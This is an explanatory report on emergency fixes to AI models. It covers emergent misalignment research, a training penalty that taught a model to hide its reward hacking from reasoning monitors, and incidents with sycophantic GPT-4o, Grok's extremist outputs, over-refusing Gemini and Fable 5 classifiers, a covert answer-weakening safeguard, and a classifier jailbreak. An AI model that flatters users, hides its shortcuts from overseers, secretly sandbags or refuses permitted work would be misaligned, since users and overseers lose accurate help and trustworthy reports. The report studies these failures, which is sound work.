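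Such changes are hard to test for because they may not show up in a single overall score. Domingues and colleagues used 3,202 test items to measure eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment behaved badly in very different ways. A patch could therefore reduce one fault and increase another while the overall score stayed the same. The researchers trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

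Some of Betley and colleagues' models seemed normal when answering plain questions but gave misaligned answers when asked to reply in code, which was closer to their training examples. Stopping training early didn't look like a reliable remedy, because the models' coding behaviour and broader misalignment didn't develop in clearly separate stages.

### Editing what a model has stored

Model editing directly changes selected weights to alter one fact or behavior. Suppose a company replaces its chief executive and a developer edits the model to give the new name. The model should also change its answer about who the finance director reports to, but keep its answer about who founded the company. The developer has to check these related answers one by one.

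Behaviours may be harder to edit than facts. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* examines a small set of patterns in a model's internal activity that fine-tuning used with each of four unrelated kinds of bad data. Blocking these patterns throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model without the bad training made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. This is strong evidence that the patterns cause the behaviour.

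Knowing where the fault sat let the researchers prevent the misaligned tendency, but the weight edits they tried after training did not remove it. That is discouraging for emergency fixes, because a developer usually learns of a fault only after training has ended.

*From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) tests for side effects by removing a model's refusals on one subject, such as cybersecurity, and then measuring its refusals on other subjects. A perfect edit would change only the refusals on the chosen subject. After teaching a model to refuse something new, a developer could likewise check whether its refusals on other subjects had changed.

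### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

Google reported in October 2026 on a training run that had suppressed the sign of a fault without removing the fault. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to see how a model reached its answer. This reasoning sometimes reveals reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. Dragan and Popa (2026) explain in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

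Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, measured by how often hacking-related terms appeared, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there would have been 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The unmentioned ones would have roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46. Someone who searched the notes only for suspicious words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half.

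An invented example shows why training can have this effect. Suppose honest work earns one point 40% of the time, a shortcut earns it 90% of the time, and mentioning the shortcut subtracts half a point. Honest work and an openly discussed shortcut then each earn 0.4 points on average, while a shortcut the model doesn't mention earns 0.9. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, so it favours taking the shortcut without mentioning it over doing the work honestly.

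In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's view that the penalty caused the change, although the evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any product. The penalty was an accident rather than an emergency fix, but a team under public pressure might do the same thing on purpose by training a model never to produce the words that caused a scandal. The Linux developers who removed an assertion to stop a crash made a similar mistake.

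Domingues and colleagues cite work by Dubiński and others in which some treatments for emergent misalignment hid it instead of removing it. The treated models passed the standard tests but misbehaved again when a prompt contained certain cues. A team that trains away a visible symptom therefore needs to check the behaviour using something the training didn't touch, which in the Google case was the solutions themselves.

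### How far the comparison with software holds

A programmer repairing one of the Linux television drivers could identify the faulty length limit, state the correct rule and test every possible length, and the repair to that driver would then be complete.

A fault in a model can rarely be traced to one place the way a software bug can be traced to a line of code. The shared patterns behind emergent misalignment are about the closest thing researchers have found to a faulty line, but editing the weights didn't remove the problem.

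The correct rule is also harder to state, because a worried parent and a poisoner may ask in identical words which household chemicals are dangerous to mix. Sharma and colleagues dealt with this by listing examples of what is allowed, such as explaining the properties of household chemicals, and what is not, such as helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. Such a list helps, but it can't settle every case in advance, and their prototype refused so much partly because its list of harmless content was too short.

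A developer also cannot test every variant. If a model's vocabulary has 50,000 words and word fragments, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts that are ten pieces long. Most are nonsense, but *DoubtProbe* (2026) describes the range of possible jailbreaks as open-ended, fast-changing and difficult to list beforehand. Cunningham and colleagues, who built one of the strongest published defences, say that no defence is perfectly robust.

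Few large programs have a complete specification or a proof of correctness either, so the contrast between software and models is easy to exaggerate. Log4j's developers, for example, couldn't list every way to trigger their flaw. Developers can still use regression tests, staged rollouts and rollbacks for models, as long as they treat the test results as estimates.

Much of an AI product is also ordinary software. During tests of Anthropic's prototype classifier, an error in the surrounding code let testers receive up to 128 more tokens (very roughly 100 words) after the classifier had correctly flagged an answer. The error made one attack seem to have broken the classifier completely. A programmer can find the cause of such a fault, correct it and write a test that fails if the fault returns.

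## What happened when AI companies hurried to correct misbehaviour?

OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google have each published accounts of AI products that got worse after a change. In most of these cases, an ordinary release caused the problem and a quick correction fixed it. Some corrections caused new faults, but most of those corrections were planned and unhurried.

### OpenAI: the flattering GPT-4o

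On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model available in ChatGPT, and everyone had it by Friday. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company responded to a model that flattered users. Staff watched early use for two days and by Sunday were sure something was wrong. Late that night they edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday they began returning to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. Some users therefore had the faulty model for up to five days.

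OpenAI hurried to correct a bad release, and no known fault came from the correction. However, rolling back the update also removed its work on memory and fresher data. OpenAI also edited the prompt and believes this removed much of the harm, but it published no measurements, so outsiders can't tell how well the edit worked or whether it had side effects.

#### How the update went wrong

OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers, and the April update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main score that had limited flattery.

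For example, suppose the main score gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If users' ratings make up 20% of the total, the candid answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. If a second change raises their share to 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. A team that tested each 20-point increase separately would see no problem.

#### Good test results and an uneasy feeling

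OpenAI's automated tests of the model generally looked good. So did its A/B tests, which compare the reactions of a small number of users trying a new model with those of other users. But those reactions included thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had just trained the model to earn. A model that had learned to flatter users would do well on such a test because of the flattery.

Some expert testers had warned that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, mainly in its tone and style. OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and its release checks did not test for it, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Managers weighed the testers' concerns against good metrics and released the model, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

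OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days before the fuller account, attributed the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback and did not mention the testers' warnings. Anyone who relied on this early version would have missed important information, as would anyone who relied on Cloudflare's first report on its December outage.

OpenAI then changed its release rules. It can now block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, even if the A/B tests look good and the only evidence of a problem is people's judgement. The company also promised to add sycophancy tests, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce small updates along with their known limitations. The new launch rule might well have stopped the April release, but it will also delay some good ones. OpenAI did not say how often its testers had felt uneasy about a model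 that turned out to be fine.

### xAI: Grok's changing instructions

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to people on the social network X, where anyone can see its mistakes. Most of its trouble in 2025 came from changes to its instructions, not from new training.

One of these changes was a true emergency fix. In February, users asked Grok 3 who in the United States deserved the death penalty, and it named Donald Trump. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) reports that xAI quickly added an instruction not to comment on death penalty cases and promised a permanent fix once it had found the cause. Such a broad instruction could have stopped Grok from answering harmless questions about the subject, but there is no report that it did.

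Users soon found another new instruction, which told Grok to ignore sources accusing Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. The xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin said an employee had added it "because they thought it would help" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). xAI removed it after users pointed it out.

#### May: an edit that skipped review

xAI said that someone changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May (Engadget, *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*). Grok began bringing up an unfounded claim of "white genocide" in South Africa when asked about baseball, animals and taxes.

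By the next day, xAI had reversed the edit to Grok's system prompt. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes the company as admitting that whoever made it had bypassed the review process for prompt changes. xAI promised to add checks, have a team monitor Grok around the clock, and publish its system prompts on GitHub. The original fault came from an unauthorised change, and reversing that change caused no known faults.

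#### July: old instructions return

The July incident was worse. xAI (2025) traced it to an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The update changed code that ran before a post reached Grok, and it accidentally added discarded instructions to the prompt. Staff noticed bad answers the next morning, and by then Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI switched Grok off on X at 3:13 p.m., about 16 hours after the update.

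To find the cause, xAI's engineers tested the effects of individual instructions, a method called ablation. They blamed three instructions. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and be engaging. These instructions might do little harm in a friendly discussion, but a reply that matches the tone of a thread full of extremist posts will be extremist too.

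xAI deleted the old instructions and checked the repair by replaying the posts and threads that had set Grok off. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) adds that the company had reorganised the whole system by the time it apologised late on Friday, three days after the shutdown.

By xAI's account, the July incident also came from a bad release, similar to Knight Capital's accidental revival of its disused Power Peg function. xAI says it tests new models with Grok's system prompt before release, but it did not say whether anyone had tested this update. In May it had promised to review prompt edits, but that review may not have covered code that could add to the prompt.

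Another possible cause is a deliberate change xAI made shortly before. Czopek reports that over the 4 July weekend, xAI added published instructions to treat subjective viewpoints from the media as biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) quotes an expert who thought that changes to Grok's prompt had encouraged the toxic posts. xAI has not published results that separate the effects of the new instructions from those of the old ones. It could measure them by giving Grok the same threads with each set alone, both sets and neither.

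#### Edits that followed complaints

The deliberate change followed a complaint about Grok's answers. In June, Grok had answered that violence by right-wing Americans tends to be more deadly, a claim that several studies support. After a user objected, Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. Under the early July instructions, Grok answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents since 2016. The two answers don't strictly contradict each other, because the first is about deaths and the second is about incidents.

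The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes a test in which the newspaper's reporters asked Grok 41 political questions, using system prompts from different dates that xAI had used. By the 11 July prompt, the answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy, though answers on social topics such as abortion still leaned left. A version of Grok for businesses, which ran without these instructions, gave much more neutral answers.

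This is good evidence that the instructions changed Grok's politics, but weaker evidence of exactly what people saw on X, because the live Grok also responded to the posts around each question.

*Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that it was unclear whether Musk was driving the July changes. In another case, after Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and the answer changed to low fertility rates (WBUR, 2025). It is therefore well established that Musk complained in public and that Grok's answers later changed in the direction he wanted, but not who ordered each edit.

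There was also no agreed way to judge whether these edits had worked. A team that blocks a jailbreak can count how often the jailbreak still succeeds, but no similar test can show whether Grok now gives the right answer about the greatest threat to civilisation. Musk's critics could therefore see a new fault in a change he considered a repair.

xAI kept correcting Grok after it came back. The company gave it new instructions on 11 July, then on 15 July restored an earlier prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers. Grok 4, a new model that xAI had released on 9 July, had a related problem. It has no surname, so when users asked for one it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. xAI had deleted the faulty instructions within a day, but what people had written about the results was still online. Grok 4 also searched for Musk's views when asked for its own. Willison (2025)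 quotes xAI's explanation and points to a new line in the prompt, which told Grok to rely on independent analysis instead of the stated beliefs of earlier versions.

### Anthropic in 2025: the workaround that hid a second bug

In August and early September 2025, three bugs made some of Claude's answers worse. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which Anthropic published that September, explains how one came from removing an old stopgap.

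When a setting called temperature is zero, Claude should always choose the most probable next token (a word or part of a word) instead of drawing one at random. In December 2024, engineers found that Claude occasionally dropped that token from consideration when running on Google's TPU chips, and they added a workaround.

Anthropic's engineers later traced the fault to rounding. Claude calculated probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the software that prepares programs for the chips converted some steps to more precise 32-bit numbers. Two steps could then identify different tokens as the most probable, and the most probable token could be dropped.

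On 26 August 2025, the engineers deployed code to deal with the rounding problem and removed the workaround, because they believed they had repaired the cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in a different step, approximate top-k, which quickly finds the most probable tokens without sorting all of them. This step was supposed to make mistakes only among the least probable tokens. For some combinations of model settings and batch size (the number of requests a chip handles together), it returned completely wrong results.

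Suppose Claude is completing the sentence "The capital of France is", with probabilities of 95% for "Paris", 3% for "the" and 2% for "Lyon". If the code that chooses the next word drops "Paris", the other two probabilities are scaled up to total 100%, and "Lyon" now has a 40% chance, even though the model computed the right answer.

Anthropic returned Claude Haiku 3.5 to the earlier code on 4 September. It did the same for Opus 3 on 12 September, after noticing that users' reports about that model fitted the same bug. It couldn't reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but rolled that model back too, as a precaution. It also replaced the shortcut with an exact method, accepting a small loss of efficiency.

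Nobody had rushed this repair. The workaround had been in place for eight months, and the engineers had built a small test case that reproduced the rounding problem. That test confirmed the cause they already knew about but couldn't reveal a second bug. The second bug was also unusually hard to catch because it could come and go depending on which operations ran before it or whether debugging tools were on.

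#### Two other bugs at the same time

The other two bugs were ordinary bad releases that made the diagnosis harder. From 5 August, Anthropic sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for very long conversations. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. A routine change in how the company spread traffic between servers then increased the share, which InfoQ (2025) reports reached 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. The third bug, which began on 25 August, sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Engineers reversed the change behind it on 2 September.

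Detailed user reports helped Anthropic find the bugs, according to *Model output quality* (2025), the company's public log of the incident. Anthropic's own tests had missed them, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, which protected users but made faults harder to reproduce. The company has since developed more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the live service.

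### Anthropic in 2026: side effects in Claude Code

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a second decline, in which three changes in March and April 2026 made Claude Code, the company's programming agent, worse. Two of those changes were attempted fixes.

After the release of Opus 4.6 in February, users complained that it sometimes thought for so long that Claude Code seemed frozen. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of thinking from high to medium. In its tests, the medium setting had made the model slightly less intelligent but had made waits much shorter. Users then reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic first made the setting easier to see, but most people kept the default, so it undid the reduction on 7 April.

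Opus 4.7 tends to write a lot, which helps it with hard problems but uses more computing power. When Anthropic released the model on 16 April, it also added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt for Claude to write no more than 25 words between tool calls, and no more than 100 in a final answer unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

On 26 March, Anthropic introduced a change that was meant to clear Claude's old reasoning once when a user resumed a conversation after an hour's break. The aim was to make resuming cheaper and faster, not to correct misbehaviour. Because of a bug, the program kept clearing the reasoning at every later turn, and Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

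#### Did the length limit harm coding?

Anthropic tested a new prompt instruction for several weeks without finding a regression. When users complained, it investigated by removing lines from the prompt one at a time and running a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic concluded that the instruction, in combination with other prompt changes, had made the models perform worse.

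The conclusion is plausible because the limit reduced the wordiness that Anthropic says helps on hard problems. The size of the harm is less certain. Anthropic reported a drop on only one test, and a small drop on one test out of many can happen by chance. Chance is less likely because two models showed the drop, but they are closely related and took the same test.

Small drops in performance are easy to miss. If Claude solves 80% of the tasks in a test and a new instruction lowers that to 77%, a team would need to run about 2,900 tasks with the instruction and the same number without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need fewer if it used the same tasks for both. Even several weeks of testing may miss such a drop if the tests are too small or measure the wrong skills.

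The bug that erased Claude's reasoning got past human reviewers, automated reviewers and several kinds of tests. It appeared only in conversations that had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it hard for staff to reproduce. When Anthropic later gave the faulty code and related code to its models Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, only Opus 4.7 found the bug.

Anthropic now says it will run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. Changes that might make Claude less capable will also get a trial period and a gradual release.

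### Google in 2024: an over-correction before launch

Google's tuning of its image generator is an older example of a correction that went too far. Google added the generator to its Gemini chatbot in early February 2024. *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024) explains that the company had tuned it to avoid known problems with such tools. For example, if someone asked for football players, Google wanted the pictures to show people of a range of ethnicities.

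The tuning did not account for requests where showing a range of people was clearly wrong, such as pictures of particular historical groups, so Gemini produced false historical images. It also became more cautious than Google had intended and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan treats these as separate faults, so fixing only the false images would have left the over-refusal in place.

Public complaints grew, including some from Musk. Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* that Google paused the feature on 22 February. Google stopped Gemini from making any pictures of people and promised extensive testing before bringing them back. The over-correction was part of a planned product launch, but the pause was hurried. Its obvious and deliberate side effect was to block ordinary requests too, such as a picture of a football player.

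### How the cases compare

The table lists the main harmful change in each case. Each time runs from the start of the change to its reversal, except in the Gemini and July Grok cases, where it runs to the shutdown.

| Case | Harmful change | Type | Who noticed | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini images, 2024 | Tuning to show a range of people | Over-correction before launch | Users | About three weeks |
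| GPT-4o, April 2025 | New training | Bad release | Users and OpenAI's staff | Up to five days |
| Grok, May 2025 | An edit to the system prompt | Unauthorised change | Users | Two days at most |
| Grok, July 2025 | Return of old instructions | Bad release, according to xAI | Users and xAI's staff | 16 hours |
| Claude, August 2025 | Removal of a workaround | Planned repair that exposed another bug | Users and Anthropic's engineers | 9 to 17 days, depending on the model |
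| Claude Code, March 2026 | Less thinking by default | Correction of slow answers | Users | 34 days |
| Claude Code, April 2026 | Limits on answer length | Correction of long answers | Anthropic, after users' complaints | 4 days |

The companies could reverse almost all of these changes. The exception was Google, which had just launched its feature and had no earlier version to restore, so it had to switch off part of the feature. But reversing a change doesn't undo the effects it has already had. People may have acted on GPT-4o's flattering advice, and programmers may still be using code that Claude wrote while it was forgetting its earlier reasoning.

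The companies corrected the most obvious faults soonest. Anyone could recognise Grok's praise of Hitler as a fault, and it lasted less than a day. Claude Code's drop in intelligence was harder to recognise because it was a matter of degree, and Anthropic reversed the change only after more than a month of complaints. The length limit might also have lasted much longer than four days if Anthropic had not already been investigating.

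None of the seven incidents is a clear case of an emergency fix breaking something else. The rushed fixes were the February patch to Grok, OpenAI's late-night prompt edit, and the shutdowns of Grok and Gemini's images. They had no known side effects apart from the lost features, but this is only weak evidence that such fixes are safe. OpenAI's edit was in use for only a day or two before the company completed the rollback, and a 3% loss in some other skill would almost certainly have gone unnoticed. The edits to Grok after Musk's complaints come closest to rushed fixes that did harm, but xAI blames the worst of the harm on a separate accident.

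#### Why these cases can't give a failure rate

Like published outage reports, these public cases are a biased sample, because companies rarely describe minor faults or fixes that worked. The public also never hears about the bad fixes that a company's tests catch, which is one reason users seem to discover nearly every fault. Journalists also cover popular chatbots more than products used by a few businesses. Anthropic accounts for three of the seven rows partly because it published two detailed postmortems, and a company that disclosed less would look better.

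The companies are also explaining their own mistakes, and an unauthorised edit or forgotten code reflects less badly on their leaders than a deliberate decision would.

The accounts contain almost no information about how many changes went well. OpenAI mentions five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, but these were planned updates rather than emergency fixes. If the April update was one of the five and the only one that failed, the failure rate was one in five, but with so few updates the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 70%.

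Grok's published prompts are a better starting point because their edit history on GitHub lists changes whether or not anything went wrong. A researcher could identify the edits that followed complaints, run the same broad set of questions with the prompts from before and after each edit, and count how often unrelated answers got worse. The count would still miss changes that never appear in the published prompts, such as the old instructions of July 2025.

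## What did the response to the 2026 Fable 5 jailbreak gain and cost?

Anthropic's response to a June 2026 jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 is a clearer case of an emergency fix with a side effect than any of the GPT-4o or Grok incidents. The fix blocked the reported jailbreak, but Anthropic acknowledged from the start that it would also block more harmless requests than before. Between the jailbreak and the fix, Anthropic withdrew the model from all users for about 18 days because of a government order.

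### 9 June: a launch with a wide safety margin

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. On the same day it gave a small group of vetted organisations Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. The underlying model finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, so Anthropic added classifiers to the public version. When they flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic tuned the classifiers to be cautious so that it could release the model both quickly and safely, and expected them to flag some harmless requests.

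Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this extra caution a safety margin. The classifier blocks clearly dangerous requests, ambiguous ones, and some that are probably harmless. Attackers often disguise a harmful request as an innocent one. If the disguise fools the classifier only slightly, the attacker gets answers to some of the probably harmless requests but still can't reach the dangerous material. Anthropic made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

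Anthropic later published the four categories it trains the cybersecurity classifier to tell apart. "Dual use" means both attackers and defenders could benefit.

| Category | Examples | What the classifier should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block |
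| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, installing patches | Allow, though the margin catches some |

Tests before the launch suggested the safeguards were strong. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. However, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial.

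At launch, fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback. This figure includes fallbacks for dangerous requests and counts sessions instead of requests, so it isn't a false-positive rate. If a typical session had 20 requests and one session in 20 had a single fallback, only one request in 400 would have fallen back. The average is also a poor guide to how often people who work on security all day see fallbacks. SecurityBrief US quotes a practitioner who mistook the 5% for a false-positive rate and found that terms central to routine defensive work triggered the fallback far more often.

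### By 11 June: hidden limits become visible

Fable 5 also had a safeguard that users couldn't see. When someone asked for help building advanced AI models, it could deliberately weaken its answer without telling them. Anthropic described this in a paragraph of the model's 319-page safety document, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026), and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. AI researchers, including some who usually side with Anthropic on safety, objected within hours of the launch.

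By 11 June, Anthropic had apologised and promised that flagged requests of this kind would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that a visible safeguard takes time because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. Anthropic said a hidden safeguard can cover a narrower range of requests, which had let it "ship quickly with very few false positives".

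The technical reasoning for hiding the safeguard is sound, because someone who sees a block can keep rewording the request until it gets through. But secrecy hides the safeguard's mistakes too. A researcher who wrongly received a weakened answer had no reason to complain, so outsiders couldn't check whether false positives were rare. The researcher might also have built something on the bad answer, which a plain refusal would have prevented.

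Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives as it refined the classifiers, but it didn't estimate how many. Most users are probably better off with a larger number of visible errors than a small number of hidden ones, because when they notice an error they can rephrase the request or try another model.

### 12 June: the government steps in

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. They used it to get the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called US officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June, and that at least five other companies contacted the administration.

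Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to a source at the company, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a national security threat without giving details. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that a formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. The order used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, even those living in the United States and working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Fable 5 was offline by about 10 p.m., after little more than three days in public use.

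The two sides disagree about what the government had asked for. In *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), White House adviser David Sacks says that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks also said the government wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the flaw.

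Both accounts could be accurate. Nobody could train and test a new classifier in 90 minutes, so Anthropic could only withdraw the model or refuse. But officials might have accepted a promise to pause access while Anthropic worked on a fix. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access" instead of dismissing the problem as isolated.

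### How serious was the bypass?

The officials based their case on the model's capabilities. One told Axios that the government didn't consider other models a national security threat, because none surpassed the level Mythos had set. The classifiers were an important barrier between the public and those capabilities, and someone had just shown a gap in them. Officials couldn't have known within a day how much more attackers might get through it. If they had wrongly left the model running, the damage could have been large and irreversible.

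Nolan also cites a report by the news site Semafor that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. If true, that would have made the matter much more urgent, but Semafor couldn't establish what the suspicion was based on, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it.

Anthropic replied that the bypass gave attackers nothing new and had reached only into the safety margin. In its tests, several less capable models found the same flaws that Amazon had reported, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. All eight other models it named, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one demonstration of an attack.

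Before the order, Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. In the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argues that the researchers hadn't bypassed a guardrail, because the model had done what defenders need it to do every day. She also says the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse at defence.

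Whether this was a jailbreak depends partly on the definition. It was one in the usual sense, because the researchers got help that the safeguards were set to withhold. Moussouris's argument works better as a claim that the safeguards shouldn't have been set to withhold that help.

About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the export controls, according to Kahn (2026). CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* quotes their view that models of this class are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Their experience with rival models is relevant evidence, but Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report, so the other signatories were probably judging it second-hand.

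The test results also don't show what Fable 5 would have found if someone had used the technique on unfamiliar code with subtler flaws. Moussouris says the researchers used code with flaws that were already public or that they had planted themselves. If weaker models can find the same flaws, the results in the report gave attackers no advantage. After working through the evidence with Amazon and the government, Anthropic said the technique exposed none of the model's unique abilities. A direct test would have used the technique on both Fable 5 and weaker models to look for difficult, unpublished flaws.

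#### Could anyone have met a stricter standard?

Anthropic also objected to the principle behind the order. It suspected that no developer could currently make a model resist every jailbreak, and warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt new releases across the industry. The UK institute's progress towards a universal jailbreak independently supports that suspicion.

Developers therefore can't currently meet a rule that a public model must have no jailbreaks. By Sacks's account, though, officials had asked only for a fix to one known jailbreak. Anthropic's objection applies to that request only if officials would have demanded the same each time somebody found another minor bypass. The two sides had no agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawing a model, and Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale with its partners.

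Some supporters of regulation disliked how the government acted. Senator Mark Warner told CyberScoop that restrictions on exporting advanced models may sometimes be warranted but need a transparent process and clear rules. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases under such a process.

### 1 July: the new classifier

On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new cybersecurity classifier, which Anthropic had trained in consultation with the government.

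The classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. It didn't say how many attempts the percentage is based on, or how well the classifier handles altered versions of the technique.

Anthropic reports that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". Their assessment is reassuring, but it covers both the old and new safeguards, so it doesn't show how much the repair added.

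The direct gain in security may have been small. The new classifier sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's tests had shown that Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. An attacker who wanted only those results could still get them unless Opus 4.8's safeguards blocked the request. The repair would matter more if the technique could also have given attackers access to abilities that only Fable 5 has. The clearest benefit of the repair was that the government let Fable 5 return.

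#### What it cost users

Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would flag harmless requests more often "during routine coding and debugging tasks", but published no false-positive rate for it and no comparison with the old one. The launch figure of under 5% of sessions describes the earlier classifiers, so it doesn't apply to the new one. A trial in shadow mode, like the one Cunningham and colleagues ran, could have shown how many more requests the new version would flag.

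The remaining evidence is mostly anecdotal. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that within days some users complained of tighter limits on coding and of blocked answers to basic biology questions. The coding complaints fit what Anthropic had announced. The biology complaints probably have another cause, because the fix targeted cybersecurity and the biology classifier had been very broad since the launch.

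In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris writes that, as she had predicted, the new safeguards made defenders fall back to a weaker model during ordinary work, while attackers could go on using GPT-5.5 and other capable models. She adds that most organisations that need help with security will never qualify for Mythos 5. Her argument that the burden falls on defenders is persuasive, but without a false-positive rate, nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether they lost one request in ten or one in a thousand.

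The shutdown itself also disrupted work for everyone who used Fable 5, whatever they used it for. Nolan reports that the British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using the model. The shutdown also took Mythos 5 away from the defenders Anthropic had chosen to receive it, for two weeks or more. Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models stayed available, so most users had a less capable substitute.

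### 7 August: a slower repair for biology

Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions, because it believed the model could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company wanted to offer the model for other work while it refined the classifier. Waiting for a better one would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The broad classifier was in effect a stopgap, and the company replaced it about two months after the launch.

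The repair took several weeks:

1. Staff rewrote the rules that define permitted and forbidden content, describing harmless uses in detail.
2. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes.
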